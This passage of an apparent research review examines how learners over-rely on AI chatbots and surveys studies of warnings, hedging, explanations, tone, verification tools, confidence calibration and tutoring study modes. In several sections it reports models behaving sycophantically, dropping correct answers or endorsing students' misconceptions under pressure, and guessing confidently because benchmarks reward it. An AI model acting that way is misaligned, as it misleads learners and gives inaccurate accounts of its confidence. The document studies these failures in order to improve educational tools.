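| **Hints requested per step** | 1.09 | 0.75 |
| **Error rate** | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| **Time per step** | 1.60 | 1.36 |

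Only the difference in hints was statistically significant (p = .02). Oddly, students asked the tutor for more help when they had just learned it might be wrong. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the students may have wanted a second hint to check the first, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. They also mention help abuse, in which students request hints instead of thinking. The logs don't show which of these happened.

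The warning didn't make students avoid the tutor, as a designer might fear. But every hint was correct, so the study can't show whether the warning would have helped students catch errors. It also can't show whether the extra hints helped them learn, because many students missed the final test when classes were cancelled. Even the increase in hints may not be due to the mention of mistakes, since the pop-up that mentioned them was also the only version that told students to think critically.

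### Warnings tested on adults

An experiment with adults comes closer to distinguishing better judgment from greater caution. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which 400 online participants solved logic problems from the Law School Admission Test or estimated quantities from images, with advice from a language model. Some saw a constant disclaimer, while others saw highlighting on words the model was unsure of, or advice that implied the answer without stating it.

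All three changes reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally did not make people better at choosing when to follow the advice. People seem mostly to have become more cautious. In some conditions, they were also more confident after making a poor decision about whether to rely on the model.

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) also describes disclaimers as ineffective, based on ratings by 52 mostly young and highly educated respondents. It didn't measure whether they had noticed the disclaimer, so it can't show whether they read and dismissed it or never saw it. Users could overlook any small notice that stays in one place, particularly after months of use.

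### Hedging every answer and giving shorter ones

A chatbot can also warn students within its replies by hedging. After their study of a statistics chatbot with planted errors, Li and colleagues tested one that expressed uncertainty in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong responses, but the effects on learning were mixed. The abstract doesn't report effect sizes or whether learners also rejected more correct responses. Li (2025) describes her research on the subject as a study of adult learners (*Towards the effective and responsible use of imperfect NLP-generated learning content*), so the participants were probably adults.

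Hedging every answer has the same weakness as a standing warning, because the hedge is just as common on right answers as on wrong ones. A hedge that appears more often when the model is likely to be wrong doesn't have this weakness. If learners adopt fewer wrong responses because they have stopped relying on the chatbot, they also lose its correct explanations. That could explain the mixed effects on learning, and the researchers recommend finding ways to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot. Students may also get used to the hedges. A student who found that 95 of 100 hedged answers were right would have good reason to ignore the next hedge.

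Shorter answers helped learners detect one kind of error, faulty logic, but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. This makes sense because a contradiction between two steps is visible in the answer itself and is harder to overlook in a shorter text. A shorter explanation might, for example, have made the negative weight in the Estonian puzzle easier to notice.

A false date or a wrong formula can be just as convincing in a short answer as in a long one. A novice would still need another source to catch the error, and shorter answers did not lead learners to open one. Shortening can also remove the step that would have revealed the mistake. The ideal answer presumably has every necessary step and little else, but the abstract doesn't describe what the researchers cut.

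### Showing the reasoning

Another way to help students judge an answer is to show the reasoning behind it. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues tested this on 47 trained tutors aged 18 to 29 and 48 online adults with an average age of 39. Participants, none of whom took part as students learning a subject, judged whether tutors had praised pupils effectively. Effective praise here meant praising a specific effort instead of saying "good job" or admiring the pupil's ability.

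For each piece of praise, participants saw GPT-4's verdict alone, with written reasoning, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. They also did some tasks without AI. GPT-4 was wrong on four of every 20 tasks, and the paper mentions no warning about errors. The figures below pool the published averages for the two groups, with d' and c calculated from them.

| What participants saw | Wrong verdicts adopted | Right verdicts rejected | d' | c |
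|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Verdict only** | 71% | 17% | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| **Verdict and highlighting** | 72% | 15% | 0.4 | −0.8 |
| **Verdict and reasoning** | 77% | 14% | 0.4 | −0.9 |
| **Verdict, reasoning and highlighting** | 78% | 12% | 0.4 | −1.0 |

Written reasoning made people more likely to adopt GPT-4's verdict whether it was right or wrong (p = .004 in both cases), and didn't help them tell right verdicts from wrong ones. Highlighting had no significant effect on how often people adopted either kind of verdict. People seem to have read the reasoning, since they took about 10 to 12 seconds per task with it and 6 to 7 seconds with the verdict alone.

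People would have made some of the errors counted here as over-reliance without GPT-4. On the tasks it got wrong, people who saw no AI advice made the same mistake 53% of the time. Seeing GPT-4's verdict and reasoning raised that to 77%.

Whether showing the reasoning does harm depends on how accurate the chatbot is. If it gave 100 verdicts and five were wrong, people who saw the reasoning would accept about 0.3 more wrong verdicts and reject about three fewer right ones. They would get more tasks right by following the chatbot more readily, though they still couldn't tell when it was wrong. Students often need to learn the reasoning itself, so hiding it to make them more cautious would do more harm than good.

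Blanchard and colleagues cite a similar result from a large preregistered study by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contained visible inconsistencies. An inconsistency helps because it suggests that the answer is wrong, while an explanation can accompany any answer, right or wrong. This is a reason to keep explanations short enough for a student to compare the steps.

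### A polite chatbot

One experiment suggests that a chatbot's politeness helped students detect its errors. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave difficult quiz questions to 196 students aged 18 to 23 at Clemson University and the US military academy at West Point. A simulated chatbot helped 120 of them, using either a neutral tone or polite phrases such as "with respect". Its answers came from Claude or ChatGPT, and nine of the 30 were deliberately wrong.

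The researchers described the study as a usability test and asked students to get the best score they could. Students saw the correct result after every question, so they could learn that the chatbot made mistakes. Students without the chatbot scored 39%, compared with 68% for those who used the neutral version and 69% for those who used the polite one.

The paper describes its rates as the shares of right and wrong answers that students accepted, but they fit the quiz scores only if they are shares of all 30 questions. The figures below are corrected so that they can be compared with those in other studies.

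| | Neutral chatbot | Polite chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers adopted** | 83% | 67% |
| **Right answers adopted** | 91% | 89% |
| **d'** | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **c** | −1.2 | −0.8 |

The paper reports that students leaned towards caution with both chatbots, but the corrected figures show that they leaned strongly towards accepting answers, though less so with the polite one. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones with the polite chatbot, which is a rare result among the changes tested here. Their trust in the two chatbots did not differ significantly. Students found the quiz more mentally demanding with the polite chatbot, and Pak and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar tone made them pay more attention.

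The rewriting may also have made some of the errors easier to spot. In the paper's example about the architect of a California mansion, the polite version of the wrong answer ends by saying that the invented architect's role "warrants polite further inquiry". Neither the neutral version nor the polite version of the right answer includes a similar phrase. If other wrong answers gained such phrases, students may have been reacting to accidental hedges or clumsy sentences instead of politeness. Even if politeness works by attracting attention, the effect may fade once students are used to it.

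### Friendly and conversational chatbots

Friendliness, unlike formal politeness, seems to make people more willing to accept a chatbot's answers. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 online adults (average age 46) six factual questions and a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The chatbot's first answer was wrong on half of the questions. For some participants that answer was neutral, and for others it opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web, and a button on each page encouraged them to.

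Yazan and colleagues emphasise that people agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong (p = .030). But the estimated effect was almost the same when it was right (p = .057), and warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement in both cases. A change in c would produce this pattern. The change may be small, because warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong, or on agreement across all six questions (p = .077).

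In a larger experiment, described in *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar also found that people considered false health information more credible when the chatbot giving it was more conversational. The researchers told 477 online participants that they were testing a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in reply. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

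Everyone in that experiment received misinformation, so it can't show whether a conversational style also makes people more likely to believe true answers. If it does, the style would both increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance, as written reasoning did. The experiment also measured how credible people found the information, not what they would do with it.

### Buttons for checking an answer

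The health assistant also appeared with nothing added, a small warning icon, a button people could click if they wished, or a button they had to click before continuing. The buttons showed whether evidence supported the assistant's reply. According to McVerry, trust fell only among people who clicked, and the icon alone did not lower it. When checking was optional, nearly half of the participants checked.

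People who choose to check may already be more suspicious than those who don't, which would make an optional button look more effective than it is. A compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry does not report separate results for optional and compulsory buttons.

A check can reduce over-reliance and under-reliance at the same time, which a standing warning can't, because the check's result depends on whether the answer is right. Suppose a student with the Florida rates, who adopts 86% of wrong answers and rejects 2.4% of right ones, puts a random half of the answers she gets through a perfect checker. Her over-reliance would fall to 43% and her under-reliance to 1.2%, and d' would rise from about 0.9 to 2.4. A real checker would make mistakes. Liao and Sundar did not test how people respond when a checker confirms a true answer or wrongly approves a false one.

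Many people will not check a chatbot's answer unless they have to. In the experiment with the warm chatbot, Yazan and colleagues recorded which web pages participants opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites on all six questions and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots less checked more, but participants don't seem to have been good at choosing what to check, since they were no more likely to visit a website when the chatbot was wrong. A student who checks every answer wastes time on the correct ones, while a student who never checks misses every error that needs a second source.

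Checking ordinary websites did not make people significantly more accurate in that experiment either. This is partly because the researchers chose questions with conflicting information online and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. A textbook would probably settle most homework questions more easily. People who consulted other AI tools got more questions right overall, but the benefit was significant only when the first chatbot was right (p = .019), not when it was wrong (p = .329).

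## How a model could help beginners judge its answers

A student who has time to check only a few of a chatbot's answers has to choose which ones, and a beginner can't easily tell from their content which are likely to be wrong. As the model writes an answer, it assigns a probability to each word it could write next, and the words it chooses tend to have lower probabilities when the answer is wrong. A chatbot could use these probabilities to decide which answers to hedge.

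### Why a hedge has to vary

Suppose a chatbot gives a student 100 answers, ten of them wrong. It hedges six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones.

| | Wrong answers | Right answers | Chance that an answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hedged** | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| **Not hedged** | 4 | 81 | about 5% |
| **All answers** | 10 | 90 | 10% |

If she checks the 15 hedged answers, she will find six errors, compared with one or two if she checks 15 at random. If the chatbot had hedged all 100, each answer would still have a 10% chance of being wrong, and she would have to choose which to check at random.

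Even a hedged answer is right 60% of the time, so a student who can't check it will usually do better keeping it than guessing. The hedge mainly helps her decide what to look up. But if she rejected every hedged answer and accepted the rest, her d' would be about 1.5, roughly twice that of the pupils who couldn't solve the maths robot's problems.

### Why models guess

Models often guess confidently when they could hedge. OpenAI traces this to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. A model that never wrote falsehoods could also serve as a test of whether a statement is true, because it would give false statements almost no probability. If the training text doesn't contain enough information for such a test to work, the model will sometimes write falsehoods. Leaving out two correction terms that are usually small, the researchers proved that

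share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × share of statements that the test gets wrong

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only learn them one at a time. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. Capital cities appear so often that models rarely get them wrong. A student is therefore more likely to get a wrong answer when asking for the exact year of a minor treaty than when asking for the definition of momentum, though a model can also reason badly about a familiar topic.

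Later training removes many of these errors and could also teach the model to say "I don't know". But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most popular benchmarks give no credit for that answer. A guess might earn a mark and can't lose one, and companies choose between models partly on these scores. OpenAI illustrates the effect with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

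| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 22% | 24% |
| **Wrong** | 26% | 75% |
| **No answer** | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, despite giving almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 marks for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a wrong one loses L marks and "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than L/(1 + L). With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of one mark, it should guess when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with a penalty of three marks, when it is more than 75% likely. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and say "I don't know" more often when an error would be serious.

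They also tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, compared its two answers and declined to answer if they disagreed. This reduced errors but also removed some correct answers, so a company that adopted it would fall in the accuracy rankings. A study tool could mark the doubtful answers as uncertain instead of withholding them, so students would still see the correct ones.

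### How well a model's confidence tracks its accuracy

A chatbot's hedges can only be as reliable as the confidence signal they are based on. Researchers often measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. A chatbot would need an AUROC of about 0.86 to hedge 60% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones, as in the example, assuming the same normal curves as d' does.

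Some current models attach a probability to the option they select. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), one such model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, scored 0.895 on 1,271 answers. It gave 979 of them a probability of at least 90%, and 26 of those (2.7%) were wrong. Solar Decide, another model in the test, gave 1,017 answers a probability that high, and 10.8% of those were wrong. A hospital or school therefore could not assume that answers given a probability of at least 90% are equally reliable from both models.

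A chatbot's stated confidence can be much less useful. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports how confident models said they were, from 0 to 100, when answering research questions. On the version with buried evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for 118 of 123 answers, but only 81% of those were right. Four of the other five answers were wrong, so low confidence was a good sign of an error, but it appeared on only four of the 26 wrong answers. Claude Fable 5's stated confidence varied more and was closer to the model's actual accuracy.

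A model's internal probabilities may also help identify wrong answers when its stated confidence does not. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) tested Qwen2-VL, a small model that reads images, on pictures degraded in various ways. The model's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% under every condition, including one in which it was right only 22% of the time. Its internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.99. A student who photographs her worksheet in poor light would want to see those probabilities, or a hedge based on them.

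OpenAI argues that a model needn't be large to recognize its limits. A small model that knows no Māori can answer that it doesn't know, while one that knows a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. In practice, larger models have usually been better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found this within every generation it tested, and more reasoning generally helped too. But newer models were not always better, and one of Google's most recent small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was the worst calibrated of all. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a small test with 108 questions per model, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.919 and GPT-5-nano 0.644, but the older GPT-4.1-nano reached 0.873.

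Companies can also train a separate component to estimate whether an answer is right. One such component in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.88. Of the answers it rated more likely right than wrong, 95% were right, but this cutoff excluded 24% of all the right answers. None of these tests used ordinary homework questions, so a company would have to test its own model's confidence on such questions before using it to decide when the model should hedge.

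### Matching the wording to the confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well readers can tell how confident a model is in its answers. They showed 301 American adults (median age 34) questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 had answered multiple-choice questions from a range of academic subjects, and GPT-4o trivia questions. Between 37% and 50% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model.

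People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. These readers were also barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60 (d' of about 0.3). The models' own probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 (d' of about 1).

In a second experiment, the researchers instructed the models to begin explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their real confidence. People gave the unsure explanations much lower ratings. But the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right, so it didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the confidence phrase and the answer.

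The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's probability. In those cases, people's estimates were closer to the models' accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than with ordinary explanations. This is good evidence that people can use hedges that match the model's probability. But nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that hedged this way throughout, and the researchers chose the cut-offs for low, medium and high confidence using the same data.

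Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve participants' own answers, probably because, like the Estonian students, they could doubt an answer but had no better one. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Most of these adults lacked expertise in the subjects, but they were not novices taking a course, who could check a doubtful answer in a textbook. Nobody tested what the participants learned.

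The experiment also shows why a company shouldn't simply instruct its chatbot to sound less sure. One question was about what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 gave the right answer, velocity, but when told to be unsure, it justified its uncertainty by adding that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together. A student would have received a misconception along with the right answer.

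### When the student suggests an answer

Many students check their work by asking a chatbot "Is it C?" *Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) tested five OpenAI models, all versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, with and without a suggestion from an imaginary student. Without a suggestion, the models got between 16% and 32% of the questions wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned a wrong answer and rose by about as much when she mentioned the right one.

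Both extremes come from GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest model. It was right 68% of the time when the student made no suggestion, about 83% when she suggested the right answer and about 53% when she suggested a wrong one. On 18.8% of questions, it switched to an answer the student had mentioned, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4.1 and 4.4% for GPT-4o.

Asking such a model to check an answer works worst for the students who most need the check. A "yes" is informative only if the model says it more often to students who are right than to students who are wrong. If it agreed with everybody, its agreement would be as uninformative as a hedge on every answer. Asking the chatbot whether it is sure of its own answer has a similar weakness. When the American physics students did this in 2023, ChatGPT mostly changed its answers from right to wrong.

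Sycophancy can also distort the probabilities that a good hedge depends on. On one question, GPT-4.1-nano gave the right answer, B, a probability of 64% and gave C 21%. After the student asked whether it was C, the probability of C rose to 99%. A hedge based on the original probabilities would have warned her, but with the new ones the model would have given her the wrong answer without a hedge.

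Arvin's models are out of date, but newer ones still differ widely. In the truss test by Apostolakis and colleagues, the simulated student who rejected her own correct solution said that her friends and professor disagreed with it and that it didn't match the answer key.

| Model | Problems solved unaided | Correct solutions confirmed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 4 Argon** | 95% | 98.5% |
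| **GPT-6 Astra** | 97% | 96.5% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 95.5% | 78% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 92% | 70.5% |
| **GLM-5.3-Flash** | 74% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon were about equally good at solving the problems, but GPT-5.6 Sol was far more likely to reject correct work. The test is harsh because a real answer key would be a good reason to recheck the work, but a model that can solve the problem should be able to explain why it still thinks the solution is right. When the simulated student had made an error and only asked "Is my work correct?", every model identified the faulty step at least 90% of the time. These solutions were neatly typed and contained a single error, so real homework would be harder to check.

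Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a student insists on a misconception, in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*. In 2,268 scripted conversations across six subjects, a simulated student stated a misconception, received a reply and then pressed the tutor to agree. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or substantially blurred the misconception in about 14% of their final replies. The rates were 16.8% for GPT-5.2 and 15.3% for Claude when the student said that her notes supported her, 18.1% and 8.9% when she asked not to be told she was wrong, and 7.7% and 17.9% when she used advanced jargon to defend her mistake.

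The true rates of sycophancy may be higher. Two models judged the replies first, and the researchers settled cases where the models disagreed. When the researchers rechecked 98 replies on which the models had agreed, they reclassified ten from acceptable to sycophantic. GPT-5.2 had flagged none of its own replies, so a company should not rely on a model to judge its own tutoring.

Kasneci and Kasneci take seriously the objections that blunt correction can discourage a student and that a tutor may be right to follow a teacher's notation. They answer that a tutor can be warm and still correct the mistake. That seems right for a clear misconception, but they did not test how real students respond to the correction.

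### What study modes do

In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students through a problem with questions and hints, adjusts to their level and sets quizzes with feedback, according to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025). If a student asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT tells her that she will learn better by working it out, as Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports. Anthropic's Claude has a Learning Mode that also guides students to an answer without doing the work for them, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*.

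OpenAI's announcement doesn't promise that study mode will signal which statements are doubtful. It warns of "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations", because at launch study mode consisted of written instructions to the model rather than new training. The announcement gives no results on learning or calibration, only comments from students, one of whom calls the feature "all-knowing". OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* says study mode works with every ChatGPT model, so two students using it may have models of very different accuracy.

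OpenAI says in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, that it is better to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-constant confidence suggests that OpenAI's models don't yet do this consistently.

Guiding questions should reduce some errors, as they probably did for LearnLM. But study mode also invites students to propose answers and then responds to them, which is where a sycophantic model does harm. A company that builds a study mode should therefore test how it responds when a student confidently gives a wrong answer, as well as how it explains a topic.

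The best evidence for guided tutoring comes from AI tutors that already had verified solutions. According to Apostolakis and colleagues, the unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot in the high-school maths experiment lowered later exam scores by 17%, and the tutoring version largely removed that harm. They also cite an AI tutor that roughly doubled learning gains in an introductory university physics course. A general study mode has no verified solution to a question a student has just typed in, so it may not do as well.

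### What students will put up with

A student can turn study mode off at any time, or open another chatbot. For *Relying on LLMs* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 16 computer science students, seven of them undergraduates, shared their recent chats and discussed a chatbot that would withhold answers. Six said they would switch if it refused to do a task. Three said this about writing an essay, two about answering a quiz question and three about writing code for a project, with some naming more than one task.

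All six students who discussed quizzes opposed limits on the chatbot's answers, though two of them said that receiving both the reasoning and the final answer made them less willing to try the problems. Four of the five who used chatbots to solve quizzes copied the answers when short of time, but all five preferred to understand the method when they had more time. The three who planned an outline before generating an essay were more open to guidance, though one of them wanted it only for important work such as a publication.

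These interviews were about an imaginary chatbot, so they can't show how many students would really leave. But they suggest that companies have a commercial reason to make chatbots answer, similar to the incentive that benchmarks create. A student would probably leave a chatbot that declined half of her questions, the share that GPT-5-thinking-mini declined on SimpleQA, for one that guessed. Hedging inconveniences her much less than a refusal, because she still gets the answer, though Lin and colleagues did not ask how students would feel about hedges.

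Students may ignore hedges instead. If the chatbot in the earlier example improved until only 3% of its answers were wrong, but still hedged 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, about 84% of its hedged answers would be right. A student who checked several and found no errors might stop checking. The chatbot could hedge fewer right answers, but unless its confidence signal also improved, it would hedge fewer wrong ones too. Participants in the Steyvers study did respond to hedges, but each saw only 40 questions in one session and never learned whether hedged answers were more likely to be wrong.

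### What to build into a model for beginners

The evidence for the possible changes varies a good deal. In the table, "inferred" means the change follows from other results, but none of these studies tested its effect on people.

| What the chatbot would do | Basis |
|---|---|
| **Hedge more often when its answer is more likely to be wrong** | Tested on others: online adults, using cases selected afterwards |
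| **Say which part is doubtful and how to check it** | Inferred |
| **Solve the problem before considering the student's suggestion** | Inferred from tests of models |
| **Stand by a correct verdict and explain it when the student objects** | Inferred from simulated conversations |
| **Work from a verified solution where one exists** | Tested on students, together with guiding questions |
| **Ask guiding questions before giving the answer** | Tested on students, together with verified solutions |
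| **Give the answer if the student still wants it** | Inferred from interviews |

It would be easy to build a chatbot that solves the problem before considering the student's suggested answer. The chatbot would pass the question to the model without the student's "Is it C?", record the model's answer and its probability, and then compare that answer with hers. Her suggestion could no longer change the probability on which the chatbot bases its hedge. The student would wait slightly longer, and the company would pay for a second run.

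Beginners may benefit most when a chatbot says which part of its answer is doubtful. If it says only "I may be wrong," they are left like the people in the Steyvers study, who doubted answers they couldn't improve. But they can act on "I read the angle at the left support as 30 degrees, so check that against your diagram" without knowing any mechanics, and chatbots do still misread diagrams. The company would need to confirm that the parts its chatbot flags are the ones likely to be wrong, or students will spend their time checking angles while the error is somewhere else.
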